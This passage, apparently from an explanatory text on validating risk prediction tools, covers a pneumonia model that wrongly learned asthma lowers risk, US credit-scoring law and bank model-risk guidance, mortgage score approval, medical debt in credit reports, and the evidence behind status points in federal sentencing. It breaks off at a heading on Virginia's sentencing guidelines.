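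A simpler model that produced readable rules had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers took this rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

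Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home and 8% die in intensive care. Every asthmatic patient in the data received intensive care, so the data show only the 8% death rate. Because that rate is below the average for all patients, a model trained on the data would recommend sending asthmatic patients home, where their risk is 20%. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose the mistake, because the asthmatic patients there also received intensive care, and correcting the mistake would lower the model's accuracy on those tests.

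The neural networks had almost certainly also learned that asthma was protective. The researchers knew several ways to fix this, but they could not inspect the networks for similar errors that nobody had noticed. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but anyone could see its weight for asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer type of readable model to data on 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the researchers suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care.

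Readable models make such errors easier to find but don't show how to correct them. Deleting asthma from the model may not be enough, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among its 46 factors and could partly stand in for it. Someone has to use medical knowledge to choose the correct weight, since the data contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. A reviewer also has to recognise the pattern as odd. That was easy with asthma, but most people would not notice a similar error in the weight of a blood test.

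### Evidence for ranking and evidence for intervening

A rule that only ranks people needs evidence that its predictions are accurate, while a rule that tells people to change a factor needs evidence that changing it helps. The pneumonia model complicates this distinction. It only ranked people, but it would have been dangerous because hospitals planned to use the ranking to decide who received care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the model good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. Insurers want to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, but a doctor deciding on admission needs to know what would happen without that care.

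| What the rule does | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts outcomes under current practice | An insurer predicts deaths from pneumonia | Accurate predictions in new data |
| Uses risk to decide who gets a treatment | Statins above a risk threshold | Accurate estimates of risk without the treatment, and evidence that the treatment works |
| Tells someone to change the factor | Drugs that suppress extra heartbeats | Evidence that this way of changing the factor improves the outcome |

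### When a trial is impossible

Randomised trials are not always possible. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to obtain unbiased data. A hospital could not, for example, send asthmatic patients home at random. Cost and size are weaker reasons for not running a trial. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Postmenopausal Hormone Prophylaxis* (1996) called trials of hormone therapy difficult because they needed so many women, but the Women's Health Initiative enrolled them.

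Researchers can't randomly assign factors such as age, but guidelines can't tell patients to change their age either, so a guideline that uses age needs evidence only that it predicts the outcome. Smoking is a harder case because people can quit, but researchers can't ethically make anyone start. The strength of the association helps rule out confounding. A confounder could fully explain a tenfold risk of lung cancer only if it were at least ten times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and raised the risk at least tenfold itself. The hormone association was less than twofold (1 ÷ 0.56 is about 1.8), so much weaker confounding could explain it.

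Better observational designs can remove some biases:

- Researchers can follow people from the day they start a treatment and compare them with similar people who didn't start. This captures early harms like those in HERS, but it doesn't correct for differences that nobody measured.
- Genetic studies, like those of C-reactive protein, can test whether a factor is a cause. They can't reveal a drug's other effects, so even a perfect genetic study of extra heartbeats would not have warned anyone about encainide.
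- Comparing people just above and just below a treatment threshold comes close to random assignment, because their risks are almost the same. It works only where doctors already follow the threshold, and it says little about people far from it.
- When a policy changes suddenly, researchers can use an interrupted time series, as in the study of corrected waiting times for kidneys.

These designs are most convincing when the effect is large. A preventive drug for healthy people usually has a small expected benefit, so a bias too small to detect could make a harmful drug look helpful. A guideline that recommends such a drug to millions of people therefore needs a trial, and with so many people eligible, it should be possible to recruit enough participants.

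## Credit scoring: legal tests, model approval and the medical-debt rule

A bank deciding whether to lend needs a score that accurately predicts default among its own applicants. It doesn't need to know why people default, because it isn't refusing loans to change how people behave. In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets a statistical test for such scores. The test covers how developers build and validate a score and what happens if the score stops working, but most lenders never have to pass it.

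### The four conditions in Regulation B

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, publishes the regulation with an official commentary. A scoring system must meet four conditions to count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound":

1. Sample: the data come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied for credit within a reasonable preceding period.
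2. Purpose: the developers built the system to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as limiting bad debts and operating costs.
3. Validation: they developed and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
4. Revalidation: the lender repeats the validation periodically and adjusts the system to keep its predictive ability.

The sample condition is hard to meet because a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has no outcomes for the applicants it refused. Suppose a bank used to refuse almost everyone with a recent bankruptcy, except people with large savings. The people it accepted probably repaid well, and a model trained on their records could learn that bankruptcy is harmless, much as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective. Developers often estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, but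 a lender can check those estimates only by lending to some applicants it would otherwise refuse.

The validation condition sets no minimum AUC and no calibration standard. Nobody outside the lender has to run the tests or approve the system before use, so there is no equivalent of the FDA. The lender decides whether it complies, and an examiner or a court may disagree later.

Regulation B also sets no interval for revalidation, whereas Congress set one by statute for the risk tools used in federal prisons. The CFPB commentary suggests two ways for a lender to check a score. The lender can calculate the delinquency rate in each score band. If 5% of borrowers in a band fell behind on payments when the developers built the score and 8% do now, the score understates their risk. The lender can also compare recent applicants with the people on whom it validated the system. This can give an early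 warning, because the lender doesn't have to wait to see who repays. But a change in applicants doesn't prove the score is wrong. A bank that attracts more low-scoring applicants will see more defaults overall, even if the rate in every band stays the same.

A lender may buy a system or build one from several lenders' data, but it must externally validate the system on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. If the system fails, it loses its legal status for that lender but may keep that status for others.

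### What the test allows: using age

Lenders whose scoring systems meet the four conditions may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor. Regulation B treats every other system as "judgmental", and a judgmental system may consider age only to assess a specific element of creditworthiness, such as whether the applicant's income will last as long as the loan. No system may use race, sex, religion, national origin or marital status as a variable, however well it predicts default.

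Even a qualifying system may not count age against people aged 62 or over. Their age must earn at least as many points as the lender's experience supports, and at least as many as the most favoured younger group receives. The following numbers are invented:

| Age | Points the data support | Points the lender may give |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 to 44 | 20 | 20 |
| 45 to 61 | 30 | 30 |
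| 62 and over | 24 | At least 30 |

If the data supported 35 points for the oldest group, the lender would have to give them 35. The rule gives up some accuracy to protect older applicants, and its text is explicit about who benefits.

A lender that leaves age out doesn't need to meet the statistical definition, as BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains. Credit bureau scores leave age out, according to BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores*, so the definition doesn't apply to the scores most Americans know. These scores can still reflect age indirectly. For example, they usually reward a long credit history, which young adults haven't had time to build.

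### Reasons for refusal

The ban on discrimination and the duty to explain refusals apply whether or not a system uses age. According to the CFPB (2014) commentary, the regulation covers all methods of evaluating credit, judgmental or statistical. A lender generally must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Telling an applicant that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

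For a points-based score, the official commentary describes a simple way to find the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark. In this invented example, the pass mark is 160:

| Factor | Average near the pass mark | Refused applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 45 | 20 | 25 |
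| Length of credit history | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 162 | 117 | 45 |

The applicant's main problems are high use of existing credit and a short credit history. The commentary also allows other methods, such as comparing the applicant with all applicants, which could rank the factors differently.

The lender must disclose the true reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repayment. This matters for machine-discovered factors, because an applicant who learns that the age of a car counted against them can at least object or correct a mistake. Complying is harder when the lender uses a neural network, because the factors interact and have no separate points. Software can estimate how much each factor contributed, but different methods can give different answers for the same refusal. The notice is also not evidence that a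 factor is valid, and an applicant who changes that factor may raise their score without becoming any more likely to repay.

In the United States this duty falls on the lender. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a related protection for applicants can also bind the company that calculates the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. EU data protection law generally prohibits such decisions when they significantly affect people, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with explicit consent. The judges worried that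 otherwise neither company would owe the applicant a proper explanation, because the bank might not know how the score worked and the bureau would say it had made no decision.

### The end of the effects test

Until July 2026, a lender could violate Regulation B by using a credit score that predicted default well and used no prohibited variable. Under the "effects test", or disparate-impact liability, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could defend the practice as meeting a legitimate business need, unless another practice would meet that need reasonably well with less disparity.

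Suppose two models predict default equally well, and validation shows that both serve the lender's business interest. The first approves 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, and the second approves 58% and 48%. Under the effects test, a lender that chose the first model would have had to explain why the second wasn't good enough. This gave lenders a reason to look for such alternatives before someone else found them.

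An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to remove disparate-impact liability from their rules and enforcement. The CFPB proposed that change to Regulation B in November. It received roughly 64,500 comments, mostly opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The bureau published the final rule on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21.

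Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Neutral criteria are still unlawful when they serve as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A machine-learning system can find a proxy for race without anyone intending it to, so a lender whose model largely reconstructs applicants' race from their shopping habits now has a much stronger defence than before.

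The CFPB based the change on its reading of the statute, not on evidence about lending. It expected lower compliance costs and less legal exposure for lenders but lacked the data to quantify them, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB also acknowledged that some consumers might face greater barriers to credit.

The court dispute is also about the text of the credit law. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, partly because that statute refers to the consequences of actions. The NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the new rule, argues that Congress modelled the credit law on employment law, where such claims were already established. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, replies that the credit law lacks the wording that usually supports such claims, and that the Supreme Court's conservative majority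 may well agree with the CFPB. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the CFPB's changed interpretation doesn't settle the question.

Fair-housing groups and two firms that test lending models for discrimination sued in Washington on May 27, 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in Boston on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

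Lenders still have reasons to test for disparities. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and some states allow disparate-impact claims over other loans, such as credit cards and car loans. The rule also left in place the duty to explain refusals, but each notice covers only one applicant's refusal, so nobody can detect a disparity between groups from it.

### Bank supervision: the 2011 guidance and its replacement

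Bank examiners provide another check. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk", the danger of losses or bad decisions from faulty or misused models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017. It covered many kinds of models, including those for credit scoring, market losses and fraud.

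The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", which meant that competent people with the right incentives and enough influence should question a model. Banks were to check a model's concept, compare its predictions with outcomes and monitor it in use. The guidance also described how to verify computer code, compare a model with alternatives and analyse overrides, cases where staff depart from the model's result. Overrides matter for credit scores because they can reveal a flaw that loan officers have noticed, or let bias back into a mechanical system.

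The three agencies replaced this guidance on April 17, 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the two versions:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with $1 billion or more in assets | Banks with over $30 billion |
| Definition of a model | Broad, including methods based on mathematical theories | Complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
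| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
| Validation methods | Detailed | Brief, with more freedom to vary them |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

The agencies' model risk guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which acts with some independence. The agencies excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Other machine-learning models, such as a neural network that predicts default, remain covered. The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

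The new guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. The agencies will not issue supervisory criticism to a bank for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor control of models.

The best argument for the change is that a community bank that buys one scorecard gains little from the validation department that a large bank needs. The industry complained that examiners had treated the 2011 guidance as a checklist, and Orrick notes that recent OCC comments supported this view. In 2025 the OCC had already told community banks that they didn't have to validate every model every year. Under the new guidance, a bank can concentrate on models with both a high risk of error and serious consequences.

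That argument supports lighter rules for small banks. It doesn't justify letting the largest banks ignore the guidance or giving independent validators lower priority. People who built a model or profit from it are less likely to look for its faults, and an examiner can check reporting lines more easily than rigour, although rigour matters more. At Duke, outsiders found the errors that the developers had missed in their own corrections.

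The AI exclusion is harder to judge. Detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months could soon be obsolete, but generative AI can influence lending even when it doesn't make the final decision. A bank could have an AI agent search its records for new risk factors and then put the best ones into an ordinary regression. The April guidance would cover the regression but apparently not the agent's search, where flukes are most likely to be mistaken for real risk factors.

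The agencies said in April that they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, which would invite comments but impose no duties. Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that by June regulators had signalled that AI was moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, and argues that banks must manage the risks anyway. But the OCC and the Federal Reserve were questioning banks about AI that month, according to a Reuters report cited by Sexton (2026) in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*.

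Opinion in September was divided. State attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thought examiners already had usable tools (Harker, 2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published their own questions and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

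On November 4 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that partly fills the gap. Following an executive order, it calls AI "super intelligence", but the term covers the same technologies as before. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and lists credit decisions among their uses. Examiners are to consider what would happen if a system failed, how much it can do without a person and how closely people supervise it. These factors count for more than technical sophistication, so a simple program that can move money may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

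The framework sets no enforceable standards either, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. Most of its advice describes what a bank "may" do. An examiner can use it to ask better questions, but a bank that answers poorly breaks no rule unless its conduct is also unsafe or unlawful.

### Approving scores for mortgages

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under federal control, buy a large share of US mortgages from lenders, so their requirements strongly influence which credit scores lenders use. For about two decades, lenders could use other scores for their own purposes but couldn't sell these companies a loan without a score from Classic FICO, a set of older models from the company FICO.

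The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 allowed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to require a credit score only if they had validated and approved the model behind it under standards set by their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). The agency issued those standards in August 2019. Developers apply when the companies invite applications, and the companies test each model for accuracy, reliability and integrity. The companies then assess the business consequences, including costs, competition and fair lending, and the FHFA reviews their decision.

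Under the rule, a score is accurate if it lets users rank borrowers by their propensity to repay, which is mostly a test of statistical discrimination. Lenders and investors can work out the default rate at each score themselves, so a ranking test makes sense as a first step. But fees and eligibility depend on particular score values, and a 700 on one model may not carry the same risk as a 700 on another. Changing the model therefore means revisiting every threshold, as with PREVENT.

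VantageScore, FICO's main competitor, is owned by the three national credit bureaus, which also sell the data that both scores use. The FHFA first proposed to bar developers with such ties from applying for approval, but its final rule let them apply.

In October 2022, more than four years after the law, the FHFA approved two models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Both use the history of a borrower's balances over time, whereas Classic FICO uses a snapshot. The agency planned for lenders to supply both scores with every loan. In July 2025 its director, Bill Pulte, announced that lenders could instead choose between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO. The choice did not include FICO 10T, although that model had passed the same assessment as VantageScore 4.0.

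Two credit-scoring models can each pass validation and still produce biased scores if lenders can choose between them. Suppose two scores are right on average, but each has independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. A lender that always submits the higher score will overstate borrowers' scores by an average of 20 ÷ √π, or about 11 points. Real scores share most of their data, so their errors overlap and the bias would be smaller. It would also be smaller if a lender had to use one model for all its loans. Competition may still be worthwhile despite this bias if it lowers prices or helps people whom the old model scored badly, but the FHFA's accuracy test doesn't measure the effect of letting lenders choose.

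### Medical debt

Americans often acquire medical debts without deciding to borrow, and many of the bills are in dispute with an insurer. But older credit scores treated an unpaid hospital bill sent to a debt collector like any other debt in collection.

In May 2014 the CFPB tested this practice in *Data Point: Medical Debt and Credit Scores*, using about 5 million credit records from 2011 to 2013. People whose debts in collection were mainly medical repaid about as well as others with scores 10 points higher. For people who had paid off their medical collections, the difference was about 20 points. The scores overstated these people's risk, which is a calibration error within a group.

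A score that is 10 points too low needs a smaller penalty for medical debt, but the right penalty could still be above zero because the finding did not rule out that medical debt has some predictive value. Score developers initially responded by reducing the penalty. FICO 9, released in 2014, ignored paid collections and gave less weight to unpaid medical collections. VantageScore went further and had removed medical collections from its two latest models by early 2023. The three credit bureaus stopped reporting paid medical collections in July 2022 and medical collections under $500 in April 2023.

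None of these companies needed a regulator's permission, but lenders didn't have to adopt the new scores. Mortgage lenders that sold loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac still had to use Classic FICO. The bureaus' deletions helped those lenders' applicants, because a debt that isn't in the file can't lower a score, but larger unpaid medical debts still counted in full.

In January 2025 the CFPB issued a rule to remove medical bills from the credit reports that lenders use. It estimated that this would delete $49 billion of debt from the records of about 15 million people. The Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts lenders' use of medical information but lets regulators make exceptions, and one had long allowed lenders to consider medical debts. The rule ended that exception and barred credit bureaus from including the debts in most reports to lenders. The CFPB cited the weak link between medical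 debt and repayment, frequent billing errors, and the pressure that collectors could put on patients.

Trade groups for credit bureaus and credit unions sued in Texas over the medical-debt rule. After the change of administration, the CFPB's new leaders agreed that the rule was unlawful. On July 11, 2025, federal judge Sean Jordan vacated it, cancelling it nationwide.

The judge decided the case on the limits of the bureau's authority. The statute allows credit bureaus to report medical debts if they code the entries to conceal the provider and the type of care, and the judge held that it also allows lenders to use that coded information. An agency can't prohibit by regulation what Congress has permitted. Even a study showing that medical debt predicts nothing would not have saved the rule, because the statute would have been the same. The judgment is also not evidence that medical debt is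 a good predictor.

Lawmakers and score developers can therefore still act on the 2014 finding. Congress could amend the statute, and several states, including Colorado and New York, have passed their own bans on reporting medical debt. The CFPB issued an interpretation in October 2025 that federal law generally overrides such state laws, though courts may disagree. Score developers can also drop the factor voluntarily. VantageScore 4.0, which Pulte announced for use in mortgages three days before the Texas ruling, already ignores medical collections.

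## Checking whether a factor adds anything: criminal history points in US federal sentencing

The US Sentencing Commission writes the guidelines for punishing federal crimes and sets the points that judges add up for a criminal record. It has twice used data on what people did after their release to check whether a factor improves predictions of reoffending, and both times the factor added almost nothing. The Commission removed one factor in 2010 but kept the other, which could add more than a year to a sentence, until 2023.

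### The parole board's score

Criminal history points come partly from a score for deciding parole, the early release of prisoners under supervision. Researchers built the Salient Factor Score from follow-up data on federal prisoners released in 1970 and checked it on two more samples from the same year. The parole board adopted it in October 1973, according to *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* (Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, 2005). The 1998 version runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning lower risk. For example, a prisoner with no prior convictions gets three points, and someone who wasn't on probation, on parole or in custody at the time of the offence gets one.

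The parole rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) treats the score as an aid that clinical judgement may override, and requires periodic review. The Parole Commission, which succeeded the board, revalidated the score about every five years.

### From points to a sentencing range

The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 created the Sentencing Commission. The Commission had too little time to develop and test its own criminal history score, so it adapted parts of the Salient Factor Score and took an item on violence from another scale. It had only indirect evidence that the resulting score would predict reoffending. It also wanted the points to reflect blame, on the view that someone with a record deserves more punishment than a first offender.

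The main rules in the original system were:

- 3 points for each prior prison sentence of more than 13 months
- 2 points for each other prison sentence of at least 60 days
- 1 point for each remaining sentence, up to a total of 4
- 2 "status points" if the person committed the new offence while still serving a sentence, including probation or parole
- 2 "recency points" if the person committed it within two years of leaving prison, or 1 if they also received status points.

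A defendant's total criminal history points put them in one of six categories, from I (0 or 1 point) to VI (13 or more). A table then combines the category with the seriousness of the offence to give a range in months. In the federal system, the prediction is therefore built into the recommended sentence, whereas some states give judges a separate risk score to consider.

The ranges were mandatory until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, as the Congressional Research Service's *How the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Work* explains. Judges must still calculate the range. From 2017 to 2021, about half of defendants with a criminal history score received a sentence within it.

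### Removing a factor and repeating the test

Researchers test what a factor adds to a score by calculating the score's AUC with and without the factor, using people whose later behaviour they know. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's staff did this for recency and status points together in 2005, and the Commission's *Revisiting Status Points* (2022) did it for status points alone.

| | 2005 study | 2022 study |
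|---|---|---|
| People | Sample of 6,062 sentenced in fiscal year 1992 | 19,505 released or put on probation in 2010 |
| Outcome | Reconviction, rearrest or breach of supervision within two years | Rearrest within eight years |
| Factors removed | Recency and status | Status |
| AUC with them | 0.6992 | 0.6507 |
| AUC without them | 0.6982 | 0.6492 |

The Commission usually reports these figures as percentages of correct predictions, 69.9% against 69.8% and 65.1% against 64.9%. But the AUC measures how often the score correctly ranks a pair of people, one who reoffended and one who didn't, as Maxfield and colleagues note in an appendix. An AUC of 65% doesn't mean the score is right about 65 people in every 100. Status points therefore put about 15 more pairs in every 10,000 in the right order. The 2022 report says instead that they improve the prediction for 15 of every 10,000 offenders,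 and a federal judge has since quoted this. The mistake doesn't affect the comparison, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.39).

Maxfield and colleagues also fitted a regression of how soon people reoffended, and both factors were statistically significant. Recency had a hazard ratio of 1.53, the highest of any factor in the score, and status had one of 1.19. But the AUC measures how well the score ranks people by whether they reoffend, and ignores how soon they do. A couple of extra points can change the order only of people whose scores were already close, and such people tend to have similar risks.

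Adding the offender's age to the score raised the AUC from 0.6992 to 0.7311, about 32 times the increase from recency and status combined. The original Commission knew that age was a strong predictor but left it out for policy reasons, so it did not choose factors on predictive value alone.

Both studies covered only US citizens, because it is hard to trace reoffending by people who have been deported. More than a quarter of the people who received status points between 2017 and 2021 were not citizens.

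The Commission removed recency points in November 2010. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Computation of Recency Criminal History Points under USSG §4A1.1(e)* (2010) reported that these points corrected just ten of 3,018 comparisons that the rest of the score got wrong. This appears to be the 2005 result for recency and status points together, since an AUC of 0.6982 means 3,018 wrong comparisons in every 10,000. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Retroactivity Impact Analysis of Parts A and B* (2023) also describes the 2010 study as an analysis of both. If the figure does cover both, the Commission already had equally good evidence against status points when it decided to keep them.

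### One defendant before and after

Of the 203,499 people sentenced between 2017 and 2021 who had at least one criminal history point, 37.5% received status points. The two points moved 61.5% of those who received them into a higher criminal history category.

Amendment 821, which took effect on November 1, 2023, abolished status points for people with six or fewer other criminal history points and cut them from two to one for everyone else. *United States v. Marcus Pettiford*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in December 2025, shows the effect on one defendant's sentence. Pettiford had pleaded guilty to two drug offences and a gun offence, committed while he was wanted for a parole violation.

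| | At sentencing in 2019 | Under Amendment 821 |
|---|---|---|
| Points for prior sentences | 5 | 5 |
| Status points | 2 | 0 |
| Category | IV | III |
| Range for the drug offences | 70–87 months | 57–71 months |
| Sentence for the drug offences | 70 months | 60 months |

Pettiford asked for a reduction of 13 months, which would have taken him to the bottom of the new range. The judge could grant only ten because one of the drug offences carries a mandatory minimum of 60 months. The gun offence adds another 60 months, so his total sentence fell from 130 months to 120. The judge cited the Commission's research and Pettiford's rehabilitation in prison.

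### Where status points did predict rearrest

Status points barely affected the AUC, but they carried information about some people. The next table compares people who had the same number of points for prior sentences and shows how the amendment changes the category of those who offended while under a sentence.

| Points for prior sentences | Old category with status points | New category | Rearrested, under a sentence | Rearrested, not under a sentence |
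|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | II | I | 48.7% | 42.2% |
| 2 | III | II | 55.4% | 48.7% |
| 3 | III | II | 59.9% | 50.1% |
| 4 | III | III | 66.3% | 59.3% |
| 5 | IV | III | 69.6% | 63.6% |
| 6 | IV | III | 66.6% | 64.3% |
| 7 | IV | IV | 73.8% | 70.4% |
| 8 | V | IV | 73.8% | 67.8% |
| 9 | V | V | 76.4% | 68.7% |
| 10 | V | V | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| 11 | VI | V | 78.9% | 74.8% |
| 12 | VI | VI | 78.5% | 72.4% |

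Among people with one to four prior points, those who had offended while under a sentence were clearly more likely to be rearrested. Among people with five or more, most of the differences were in the same direction, but none met the Commission's strict standard of significance (p below 0.01).

Two status points was also about the right number to add for people with short records. People with three points from prior sentences and two status points had a 59.9% rearrest rate, fairly close to the 63.6% for people with five points from prior sentences alone. Under the amendment, they count as three-point offenders, a group with a 50.1% rate. This change made the score less well calibrated for them, which a test based only on AUC can't detect.

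The Commission abolished status points for people with short records and kept them for people with long ones. If prediction were the only purpose, it should have considered doing the opposite.

### Do status points express blame?

The main argument for keeping status points is that they also punish disobedience. A person who sells drugs while on probation has broken the terms a court set, and many people would consider that a reason for a longer sentence even if recidivism studies showed that it did not predict reoffending.

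In *Amendment 821*, the U.S. Sentencing Commission pointed out that courts can punish the breach separately. If a court revokes someone's supervised release, it can impose prison time on top of the new sentence, and that time may also add criminal history points. With status points as well, the same breach could count three times. The Commission still kept one status point for people with longer records because, in its view, reoffending under a sentence and a long record together show a "perceived lack of respect for the law".

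Neither the argument about double punishment nor the one about respect for the law is a reason to draw the line at seven points. The first is a good argument, but it applies equally to people with seven or more points, who still get a status point. People with fewer points broke the same kind of court order, so the argument about respect for the law applies to them too.

The rule looks more like a compromise. The Commission had proposed three options for reducing the effect of status points (Department of Justice, 2023). FAMM (2023), a sentencing reform group, and its allies urged the Commission to eliminate the points entirely, arguing that the data supported this and that it would reduce racial disparities. Between 2017 and 2021, Black people made up 32.7% of those who received status points, compared with 21.7% of those who had a criminal history score but received no status points.

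The U.S. Sentencing Commission addressed blame more directly in 2010, when its *Amendment 742* cited testimony that people who reoffend soon after prison may be struggling to return to normal life and aren't necessarily more culpable. This testimony challenges the moral argument for recency points as well as the statistical one.

### Reopening old sentences

Courts refused to apply the 2010 change to people already sentenced, as the decisions collected in *United States v. Adams* show. In 2023 the Commission made the change to status points retroactive, so courts could order sentence reductions that took effect on or after February 1, 2024.

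The Sentencing Commission's staff estimated that 50,545 federal prisoners had received status points and that 11,495 of them would get a lower sentencing range. If judges granted every possible reduction, their average sentence would fall from 120 months to 106. The most common reason for not qualifying was that losing one or two points left the prisoner in the same criminal history category, as it does for someone with four or seven points from prior convictions.

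By March 31, 2026, judges had granted 5,901 of 17,218 requests (34.3%), according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Part A of the 2023 Criminal History Amendment Retroactivity Data Report* (2026). The average reduction was 12 months. Many of the people refused couldn't have benefited, as the reasons judges gave most often were that the prisoner had never received status points or that their criminal history category stayed the same.

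Judges have granted only about half as many reductions as there were prisoners the staff thought eligible. Some of the others will have left prison before a judge could rule, since the staff expected 3,163 of them to finish their existing sentences within a year of November 2023. Judges also turned down some eligible prisoners because of the seriousness of their crimes or their conduct in prison.

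Where a prisoner was sentenced may also have mattered. The staff estimated that 68 people were eligible in the Eastern District of Wisconsin, where judges granted 4 reductions, and 63 in Nebraska, where they granted 48. Prisoners themselves requested about three-quarters of the reductions that were granted, and courts started the rest, whereas the transplant network ordered hospitals to look for every patient who was owed waiting time.

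Judges also have less freedom in these cases than at an original sentencing, where the guideline ranges are advisory. The Commission's policy on retroactive reductions is binding and generally forbids going below the new range. A federal appeals court relied on that policy in *USA v. Kheyre* (2026) when it upheld a refusal to reduce a sentence.

### Why it took 18 years

The Commission was unusually well placed to test its own rule. Federal courts must send it the documents from every serious case, the FBI gives it records of later arrests under an agreement, and it can propose amendments that take effect unless Congress blocks them. The Commission published evidence against status points, even though a body that tests its own rules might be tempted to hide bad results. It also published the higher rearrest rates among people with short records, which don't support the amendment it later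 chose.

The data were available long before the Commission acted on them. Maxfield and colleagues wrote their 2005 report mainly to compare the criminal history score with the parole score, and they tested status and recency only as a pair. They said their results were no reason to suspend the score.

Judges' behaviour may explain why the Commission removed recency points first. It began its review partly because judges often cited criminal history when they sentenced below the guideline range, particularly in cases with recency points. Judges showed no similar pattern with status points. Between 2017 and 2021, they cited criminal history in 13.3% of below-range sentences for people with status points and 12.6% for people without them.

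When the Commission published its study of status points in June 2022, it had only one voting member, and it needs four votes to adopt an amendment. It had regained a quorum by 2023 (Criminal Legal News, *SCOTUS Announces Sentencing Disparities Created by Nonretroactive Statutory Amendments Cannot Constitute Extraordinary*), and it adopted the change that April. But a shortage of members can't explain the whole delay, because the Commission amended other guidelines in 2014 and 2018.

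It also had no deadline. The original Commission had promised only to review new data as they became available. In the five years to 2021 alone, status points moved 46,978 people into a higher criminal history category.

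## What judges do with a risk score: Virginia's sentencing guidelines

Virginia's judges, unlike federal judges, get a recommendation based on a risk score for some defendants, in addition to the ordinary guideline range. They can ignore this recommendation without giving a reason, and they do about half the time. The legislature wanted the score to keep low-risk people out of prison and jail, but the share of offenders incarcerated didn't fall after courts started using it.

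### From a legislative order to a score

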